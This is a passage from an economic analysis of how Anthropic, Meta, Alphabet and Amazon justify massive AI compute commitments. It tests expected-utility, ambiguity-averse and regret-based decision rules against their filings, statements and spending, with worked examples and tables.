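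On October 26 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company publishes before first selling shares to the public. Press estimates of the commitments in it varied. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. The amended version of November 2 put it at $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026).

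That is about $105 billion a year until then. The full $895.4 billion, spread over many years, is less than one year of the purchase Amodei had ruled out, but paying it still depends on large revenue growth. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. At that ratio, it would need about $219 billion in annual revenue to pay $105 billion a year, more than three times its third-quarter rate.

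Anthropic must pay much of the money it has committed to compute even if its customers use very little, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. A prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence of what managers think is likely. But Amodei has continued to describe the problem in the same way. In November he told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic needed, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

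The terms of the contracts are better evidence, because companies usually have to pay for flexibility. About $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or include a right to terminate. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can leave if demand falls, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX could also leave before the replacement capacity is ready. Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly twice what falls due in the year to September 2027.

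### Meta's case for building early

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought it would take five years, seven, or longer. Given this range, he thought Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that it would be ready for the most optimistic cases.

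He said that if superintelligence came soon, Meta would be in an ideal position to benefit. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, which he said could profitably use much more than it had. He also described strong demand for compute from outside the company. In the worst case, he said, Meta would build more slowly until it needed what it had already built.

The argument depends on how much Meta would lose on spare capacity. Suppose the stand-alone firm could use most of its buildout for advertising if AI arrived late, so that it lost $10 billion instead of $50 billion. Its threshold would fall from 0.20 to 10/210, or about 0.048. Building would then beat waiting at every probability in the range from 0.05 to 0.40, so the firm would build under expected utility, maxmin or minimax regret. If Zuckerberg was right about the spare capacity, we do not need a theory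 of ambiguity to explain his decision.

Meta had some evidence for Zuckerberg's claim. He said that better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% that quarter. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, described a trial in which a new ad-ranking system that used more compute and data than earlier ones raised Instagram users' response rate by more than 2%. These results show that Meta could use more compute profitably, but not that it could keep earning similar returns on several times as much.

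Zuckerberg's range also described what other people believed. He did not say which dates he took seriously himself, or how likely he thought each was. A chief executive with a firm private estimate could give the same speech to persuade investors who disagree about timelines that the plan is good whichever timeline proves correct.

What Meta did in 2026 only partly matches what Zuckerberg said. The company raised its spending plans twice, and the October range of $135–145 billion is about double what it expected to spend in 2025. Its quarterly free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to below zero a year later. On the October 2026 call, Meta attributed part of its need for compute to Muse, its new AI model. It said that Muse took a lot of compute to run, but that the running cost should fall to less than a tenth of its current level within a year and that Muse would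 be profitable once its revenue was large enough. Meta was thus using capacity for a new product not yet shown to be profitable, whereas Zuckerberg's fallback had been an established, profitable business.

Meta also has not had to test the worst case, in which it builds more slowly for a while. Slowing down would now save less than the speech implied. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying to lease the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Meta would still owe those lease payments if it started fewer new projects.

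Li described how Meta was also keeping its choices open by preparing data centre sites so that it could add capacity quickly, and by forming partnerships that gave it "option value" for future needs. This resembles the staged plan in the earlier example, where the firm secured land and power before it ordered chips. Any company that expects to learn more would value such options, even if it assigned a single probability to each outcome.

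### Alphabet and Amazon point to customers

Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, Ruth Porat, defended the buildout without mentioning timelines. In October 2026 Shontell asked her about a warning from Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies. Wood thinks the most likely long-term result of the AI boom is "massive capital destruction" in the United States, because cheaper Chinese models will turn AI into a commodity. Porat called the criticism illogical, given that demand was so strong that Alphabet was short of capacity. She added that the buildout was still at an early stage compared with the economic value Alphabet expects from AI.

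The reply only partly answers Wood. A shortage shows that Alphabet can fill its servers now, but Alphabet expects those servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. Customers might want just as much AI in 2030 but pay much less for it. Wood's argument would apply even if transformative AI came early, because the stand-alone firm earns its $200 billion only if it keeps a good share of the value AI creates.

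Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also justified the spending by pointing to demand. On the company's October call, Amazon forecast that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Jassy conceded that it might be more convenient if the opportunity arrived over 25 years and Amazon could spread out the spending, but he called it a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said the company could fund the plan. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in either Amazon's or Alphabet's remarks.

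Both companies were speaking to shareholders and commentators, so they had good reason to sound confident. But they could have claimed that superintelligence was close, which Zuckerberg allowed was possible, and they talked about customers instead.

### Which reading fits

Any of the four readings could explain a large buildout. They differ in what else we would expect to see.

| Reading | What we would expect | Evidence so far |
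|---|---|---|
| Expected value with bankruptcy costs | A company stops near the largest loss it could survive, and buys more once it has more cash, even if its forecast is the same | Anthropic refused to plan for $1 trillion a year, then expanded its commitments in a year when it raised over $110 billion |
| Robust choice by an exposed firm | A company may build although its own best forecast favours waiting, because it fears for its existing business | No executive has said this, and their forecasts are private |
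| Minimax regret | A company counts missed gains as costs, and options it rejects can change its choice | Executives talk about missed opportunities, but rejected plans are secret |
| Plain optimism | A company buys all it can get and pays little for ways out | Spending is at a record, but Anthropic and Meta have both kept some flexibility |

The contrast between Anthropic and Meta is the best evidence that the cost of failure matters. Amodei gave even odds that the technology would arrive within three years, yet held back on buying capacity, while Zuckerberg allowed for seven years or longer and built capacity early. If belief in the technology alone determined spending, we would expect the reverse. The difference makes sense given what each company could do with spare capacity. Meta could use it in its advertising business, which had just earned most of the company's $20.5 billion quarterly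 operating profit. Amodei said that an AI developer with too few customers would have more compute for research, which might lead to better models but would not pay that year's bills.

Anthropic's purchases are weaker evidence for this reading. The company committed to more computing capacity after it raised more money, but its revenue also grew quickly, and an optimist would have bought more because of that growth alone.

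The danger of bankruptcy is the simplest explanation of why Anthropic did not make the larger purchase. Ambiguity could explain the contrast with Meta if Meta were exposed and Anthropic were not, since under maxmin the exposed firm builds and the stand-alone firm waits. But Anthropic has at least as much to lose by falling behind, which should have pushed it towards the larger purchase. Amodei told Patel that a developer which stopped training new models would soon have no demand. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

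Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 114% higher than a year earlier, and Amazon's was 118% higher, although investors worry more about Alphabet's search business than about Amazon's shops and cloud services. If exposure mattered a great deal, we might also expect Alphabet's spending to have grown faster. This is a crude test, because some of Amazon's spending has nothing to do with AI, and its cloud business could also lose customers to a rival with more capacity.

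Minimax regret is close to how Amodei described the decision, since he weighed the risk of buying too little against the risk of buying too much. To apply the rule to his example, suppose the compute that customers will pay for could be anything from $250 billion to $1 trillion a year. If Anthropic buys $x billion, its largest regret from buying too much is x − 250. Its largest regret from buying too little is half of 1000 − x, because it forgoes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of demand it misses. The two are equal when x is 500, so this rule also leads to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, not trillions.

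But if customers wanted only $250 billion of compute, a company that had bought $500 billion would lose $125 billion in a year. That is nearly all the cash Anthropic held in June, and more than it raised in the first half of 2026. An expected-value company that considered the two ends of the range equally likely would buy only $250 billion, because it would need a two-thirds chance of selling any more and would have only a one-half chance. Anthropic's commitments average about $105 billion a year to 2030, much closer to this cautious figure than to the regret-minimising one. The comparison is rough, because the range is invented and suppliers may not have been able to deliver more.

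Zuckerberg sounds even more like someone minimising regret. He considered how the plan would do in each scenario and gave no probabilities. But as long as spare capacity was cheap, building was the better choice under every decision rule, so we cannot infer from his decision which rule he used.

Optimism about customer demand alone is enough to explain what Alphabet and Amazon say, and much of what they do. It explains Anthropic's decisions less well, because a company guided only by optimism would have planned for tenfold growth. Amodei suspected that some other companies had not worked through the risks and were spending because it sounded cool. He runs a competitor and may be unfair to them, but if he is right, no theory of choice describes those companies very closely.

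A robust model adds most to the part of Amodei's account about the delay between the technology and the revenue. He gave odds for the technology but only a range of one to five years for the delay. A company that planned for an average delay would buy more computing capacity than a company that guarded against a long delay. If Anthropic bought less than its best forecast and the risk of bankruptcy together justified, uncertainty about the delay could explain the difference. Checking this would require the company's internal revenue forecasts.

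Ambiguity could also come to matter more at Meta and Alphabet. It makes no difference to a firm that loses only $10 billion on late arrival, but if the loss goes back up to $50 billion, the stand-alone firm waits under maxmin while the exposed firm builds. Negative cash flow, long leases and products that do not yet pay for themselves all make spare capacity more expensive, which moves these companies closer to the case where the two firms choose differently. If demand weakened and Alphabet kept building despite its own forecasts of a poor return, fear for its search business would explain the decision better than expected value would. So far, demand has been strong enough that Alphabet has not had to make that choice.

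## What AI spending reveals about timelines if firms are ambiguity-averse

An observer can infer something about a company's beliefs from its decision to build. If the company maximises expected utility, the decision implies that it put one probability at or above some minimum. If it follows another rule, the decision usually implies a condition on a range of probabilities, and that condition can be stronger or weaker than the minimum.

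### Working backwards from a choice

The table gives the answers for the running example. As before, a and b are the lowest and highest probabilities of early arrival that a firm considers credible, and p is the probability used by a firm that has a single estimate. A firm exactly on a boundary could make either choice.

| Rule | Stand-alone firm builds | Stand-alone firm waits | Exposed firm builds | Exposed firm waits |
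|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p ≥ 0.20 | p ≤ 0.20 | p ≥ 0.125 | p ≤ 0.125 |
| Maxmin | a ≥ 0.20 | a ≤ 0.20 | 250a + 150b ≥ 50 | 250a + 150b ≤ 50 |
| Minimax regret with a set of probabilities | (a + b)/2 ≥ 0.20 | (a + b)/2 ≤ 0.20 | (a + b)/2 ≥ 0.125 | (a + b)/2 ≤ 0.125 |
| Savage's minimax regret | Early arrival is possible | Early arrival is impossible | Early arrival is possible | Early arrival is impossible |
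| Bewley's rule, with waiting as the status quo | a ≥ 0.20 | a ≤ 0.20 | a ≥ 0.125 | a ≤ 0.125 |
| Bewley's rule, with building as the status quo | b ≥ 0.20 | b ≤ 0.20 | b ≥ 0.125 | b ≤ 0.125 |

If a stand-alone firm follows maxmin and builds, the lowest probability of early arrival it takes seriously is at least 20%. An observer who assumed the firm was maximising expected utility would underestimate its confidence. If the firm waits, we learn very little, because even a firm that considered probabilities from 15% to 95% would wait.

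An exposed firm's decision to wait is better evidence of its beliefs than a decision to build. The firm builds when its probabilities for early arrival range from 0 to one third, so a firm that builds may still take seriously the view that early arrival is impossible. But if it waits, the top of its range can be no higher than one third and the bottom no higher than 0.125. A decision not to build by a company that could lose its main business to AI is therefore fairly good evidence that the company doubts early arrival.

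Smooth ambiguity and robust control give similar results for the stand-alone firm. Under either rule, a firm never values a plan above its expected value at the firm's average or reference probability. Waiting is worth exactly zero to the stand-alone firm, so if it builds, that probability must be at least 0.20. This minimum doesn't apply to the exposed firm, because ambiguity lowers the value it places on both building and waiting. Its threshold for building under robust control was 0.14 or 0.079, depending on how strongly it feared error.

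An observer therefore needs to know both which rule a company follows and whether it is exposed. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes AI firms as facing risks on both sides, since they could build more than customers want or lose users to competitors, which seems closer to the exposed firm. If we know the payoffs but not the rule or the kind of firm, we can still infer from a decision to build that the firm considers some probability of at least 0.125 credible. But this inference fails under Savage's regret rule, and it means little under robust control, where the firm considers every probability to some degree.

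The size of a partial buildout can add some information. If a firm uses minimax regret with a set of probabilities ranging from a to b, building a fraction x of the project reveals that xa + (1 − x)b equals its threshold. For example, if a stand-alone firm builds half, the midpoint of its range must be 0.20. An exposed maxmin firm that builds three eighths reveals only that its range includes 0.125.

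### Fear of a wrong model can look like a different discount rate

Even decades of investment data may not show whether a decision maker fears that its model is wrong. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) studies a household that receives an uncertain income and decides each quarter how much to consume and invest. As in robust control, the household guards against the possibility that its income forecast is wrong. Fear of a wrong forecast makes it save more, while impatience would make it save less.

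Hansen and colleagues proved that the two effects can cancel exactly. A patient household that trusts its forecast and a less patient one that doubts it will then consume and invest the same amounts in every quarter, whatever happens to their incomes. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, an online lecture, gives the formula

β′ = β − vβ/[θ(1 − β)],

where β and β′ are the discount factors of the trusting and fearful households, v is the variance of the surprises in consumption, and θ is the penalty that limits the fear. In the lecture's example, β is 0.95 and v is about 0.023. With θ at about 15, β′ is 0.92. The trusting household discounts the future at 5.3% per period and the fearful one at 8.5%, yet nobody could tell them apart from what they spend and save. The fear is not extreme either. With 40 periods of data, a statistician choosing between the household's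 model and the one it fears would be wrong a third of the time.

But the two households would value assets differently. The fearful household values them using its worst-case probabilities, so it demands a higher return on anything that would lose value in the cases it fears. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, shows that even small fears noticeably affect prices. If the household fears that the average shock is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the highest available extra return per unit of volatility rises by about 0.10. Hansen and colleagues could therefore estimate the model from American consumption and investment data for 1970–1996 as though there were no fear, then use asset prices to judge how much there was.

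The result assumes that the household has quadratic utility, can adjust its investment freely every quarter, and faces many normally distributed income shocks. It also assumes that the household earns a fixed return on its capital, knows that return, and, in the benchmark case, has impatience that the return exactly offsets. The pricing result further requires that identical households trade assets with one another.

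These assumptions fit AI companies poorly, because a company can't easily reverse a buildout and AI's arrival is a single event with no past record. The direction of the effect may differ too. Fear makes the household invest more because it doubts its income but trusts the return on its capital, while a stand-alone firm doubts the return itself and so invests less. The exposed firm is somewhat more like the household, because it invests partly to make up for income it might lose.

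A simpler version of the same problem does apply to AI companies. Suppose a stand-alone firm can pay $50 billion now to receive $250 billion in four years if AI has arrived by then. One firm is sure the probability is 0.30 and discounts the future at 10.7% a year. Another follows maxmin with a range from 0.20 to 0.40 and does not discount at all. Both firms value the project at what it costs. They would also agree about any other project that paid out only on arrival after four years, because the first firm's discounting has the same effect as the second firm's pessimism. An observer who sees one of them invest but doesn't know its discount rate can't tell which kind of firm it is.

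Asset prices are less useful here than they were to Hansen and colleagues because there is no record of AI's arrival from which to estimate beliefs first. An analyst would have to infer both belief and fear from the same prices.

### Tests that can separate the theories

Researchers can reveal the difference in an experiment by varying prices. Suppose a person repeatedly divides a budget between a claim that pays a dollar on early arrival and one that pays a dollar on late arrival, at different prices each time. Holding equal amounts of both guarantees the same payout either way. A risk-averse expected-utility buyer who is sure the probability of early arrival is 0.225 will hold equal amounts only when the early claim costs 22.5% of the combined price of the two. A maxmin buyer with a range from 0.05 to 0.40 will do so whenever that share is between 5% and 40%.

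*Ambiguity Revealed* (Bayer, Bose and colleagues, 2013) derives the conditions that such choices must meet under smooth ambiguity and a broad family of robust rules. Expected utility, maxmin and the multiplier version of robust control are special cases. The tests do not assume a particular utility function, so a person cannot fail one merely because the analyst assumed the wrong function. To test maxmin with two states, an analyst looks for one probability of early arrival that explains the choices that pay more if arrival is early, and another, at least as high, that explains the choices that pay more if it is late. Under expected utility, the two probabilities must be equal.

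Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a method that also works for people who like risk. The analyst only has to check a finite grid made from the amounts people chose. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they applied the method to an experiment in which each participant made 50 choices. More than 80% of participants came close to maximising some utility function, and more than half of those also came close to maximising expected utility. Randomly generated choices almost never fitted expected utility, so the test could distinguish participants' choices from random ones. But participants knew the odds, so although the results show that the method works, they don't show whether people avoid ambiguity.

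Evidence from experiments with unknown odds is mixed. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) tested students and a broader sample of American adults, using urns and simulated share prices. Most participants maximised some utility function, but few satisfied expected utility. Maxmin explained their choices no better, and only one participant fitted maxmin without also fitting expected utility. People's answers to Ellsberg's questions were unrelated to how far their market choices departed from expected utility, which weakens the case for predicting investment from choices about urns.

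*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses data from an earlier portfolio experiment and finds that ambiguity aversion could play a considerable role. The measured departures from expected utility were stable across different parts of each person's data and larger than those of simulated participants. These results may be compatible with those of Echenique and colleagues, who used a different experiment and tested only one ambiguity model, maxmin. People could dislike ambiguity without following that model. Demuynck and Staner (2024), in *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility*, provide a test that remains practical with many observations, which should help settle the question.

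These tests need the price of a payoff in each state and several choices by the same decision maker, whose beliefs must stay the same throughout. AI companies provide almost none of this. A data centre comes as one package of payoffs, with no separate price for what it earns if advanced AI arrives early. A company makes few decisions of this size, and its beliefs may change between them. Combining the largest companies would add usable observations only if they shared the same beliefs and attitude to ambiguity.

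### What changes in a model fitted to AI investment

Wachter and Wachter use single probabilities throughout. They inferred the productivity factor of 2.7 from spending and took a long-run chance of about 4% a year from share prices, but they assumed the 50% chances of further booms in 2029 and 2030.

In their model, the best amount of AI capital to hold is proportional to (1 + 0.93p)^1.5, where p is the probability of another boom of the same size next year. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases that amount from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, which requires $1,715 billion of investment in 2028. Suppose companies consider any probability from 0.20 to 0.80 credible and follow maxmin. They would plan for 0.20, the worst case in this model, because AI capital benefits from a boom and companies have no other business to lose. They would then invest about $907 billion in 2028, just over half as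 much, even though the middle of their range is still 0.5.

Ambiguity aversion also changes what can be inferred from spending. If companies invested $1,715 billion in 2028, that would imply they put the chance of a boom at 50% if they used a single probability, but under maxmin, 50% would be the lowest chance they considered credible. A company that feared losing its existing business could spend as much while thinking a boom less likely, but the model doesn't include such a company.

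The economic growth forecast would become a range. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI adds about 5% to the size of the economy by 2030 if there are no further booms, 20% if there is one and 58% if there are two. With their probabilities, the average is about 26%. It falls to 12% if the yearly chance of a boom is 0.20, and rises to 44% if the chance is 0.80. A government planning with the model would have little reason to prefer the 26% figure, because the investment data don't support any particular probability.

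Even the estimate of 2.7 could move in either direction. If a quarter of the spending through 2027 were insurance against losing existing business, the rest would imply a factor of about 2.1. But growing ambiguity might also lead companies to demand a higher return, and the required return cancels out of the model's estimate only if it stays constant. If it had risen from 15% to 20% since 2022, the same spending would imply a factor of about 3.2.

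Wachter and Wachter also calculate the factor for each company separately, assuming that all of its investment serves its own AI business. It ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle. These companies buy similar chips and follow the same research, so their views of the technology probably don't differ that much. Their starting points explain part of the gap, since Amazon's earlier spending included warehouses and Oracle started from a small base. Differences in exposure could explain some of the rest, if more exposed companies invest more as insurance. An observer who ignored exposure would mistake that extra investment for optimism.

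The long-run chance of 4% depends on assumptions about investors. Wachter and Wachter combine a dividend yield of about 1% with a required return of about 8%, which implies dividend growth of about 7% a year. They calculate how often booms must occur to produce that growth. If investors demanded one more percentage point of return to compensate for ambiguity, the implied chance would rise to about 4.7%. The increase would make little difference over the next few years but would matter over several decades.

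One of their main points holds under every decision rule: unless productivity has risen a great deal, much of the investment will lose money. This is a condition for the spending to pay off. Inferring what managers believe from that spending also requires a theory of how they make choices.

### Can a suitable range explain any spending?

A critic could object that robust theories fit either choice about AI spending, so they don't explain why a company builds or waits. If a company builds, we can call it exposed or give it a range that starts above 0.20. If it waits, we can call it stand-alone and lower the bottom of the range.

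The objection is right about a single choice, but it applies to expected utility too, since an observer can raise or lower p just as easily. Polisson and colleagues score a theory by taking the share of people whose choices fit it and subtracting the share of randomly generated choices that would also fit. For a single decision to build or wait, either choice fits both expected utility and maxmin, so both theories score zero. Maxmin is still more flexible because it has two numbers to adjust instead of one, and alpha-maxmin adds a third.

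However, with enough observed choices, maxmin may not fit even when the analyst can pick any range. Echenique and colleagues let the range differ for each participant, and maxmin still failed for most of them. The theory also makes predictions across projects. If a stand-alone maxmin firm builds the original project, the bottom of its range must be at least 0.20, so it should also accept any other project that pays only on early arrival and has a threshold of 0.15. If it refuses one while its beliefs are unchanged, no range can explain both decisions.

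In robust control, detection error probabilities can also rule out extreme fears, as in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002). A common guideline is to accept a feared model only if the error probability is at least 20%.

That test sets no useful limit for AI timelines, but an analyst can instead fix the range before looking at the spending, for example by using published forecasts or the scenarios in a company's planning documents. People could still dispute the choice of forecasts, but nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the result. Until someone does this, a robust account of past AI spending is a possible explanation, but the spending itself does little to support it.

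### Observations that would count against a robust reading

Some patterns in future spending would be hard to reconcile with maxmin, such as a steady response to small pieces of news about when AI will arrive. Suppose an exposed firm can build any fraction of the project and gets protection in proportion. The table compares a risk-averse firm, which has a single probability and the utility function used earlier, −exp(−x/200), with a maxmin firm whose range extends 0.05 on either side of that probability.

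| Probability, or middle of the range | Risk-averse firm builds | Maxmin firm builds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.125 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 37.5% |
| 0.20 | 65% | 100% |

The risk-averse firm changes its plan with every piece of news, while the maxmin firm builds nothing until its whole range is above 0.125, and then builds everything. The maxmin firm's lack of response resembles the inertia in Bewley's rule.

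The largest AI companies revised their 2026 spending plans by moderate amounts during the year, which looks more like the first firm. But strong customer demand and late deliveries could also explain those revisions. A better test would use news that changed forecasts of AI's arrival without affecting current sales, such as an unexpected research result. If a company regularly adjusted its spending plans a little after such news, maxmin would describe it poorly. Smooth ambiguity and robust control could still fit, since they also predict gradual changes. Unchanged plans would not prove maxmin right, because a company that can't reverse its investment may ignore small news even if it uses a single probability.

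Growing disagreement among forecasters provides a broader test. Suppose the forecasts a stand-alone firm trusts spread from 0.25–0.35 to 0.10–0.50, while their average stays at 0.30. Under expected utility, building is still worth $25 billion. Under maxmin, its value falls from $12.5 billion to −$25 billion, and the firm waits. Building also becomes less attractive under the smooth rule. If companies with little existing business to protect kept expanding through such a change, that would count against most forms of ambiguity aversion. The exposed firm would build in both cases, so its behaviour would not be evidence either way.

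Contract terms could provide more direct evidence. Suppose a firm that is already building can buy an option on extra capacity that is worth $10 billion if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. If the firm assigns early arrival a single probability of 0.225, it would pay up to $2.25 billion. A maxmin firm with a range from 0.05 to 0.40 would pay at most $0.5 billion, because late arrival is already its worst case and it would value the option using 0.05. If it paid $2 billion, that range could not be right. A firm that was waiting and had an existing business to protect might pay much more for the same option, since the option would pay off when early arrival hurt that business.

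A right to cancel is less informative. If it saved $10 billion when arrival was late, it would be worth $9.5 billion to the maxmin builder and $7.75 billion to the builder with a single probability. Both would want it, and so would a company afraid of bankruptcy, so Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice is compatible with every theory considered here. An observer would learn more from what Anthropic gave up to get that right, but working that out would require knowing the price of the same capacity without it.
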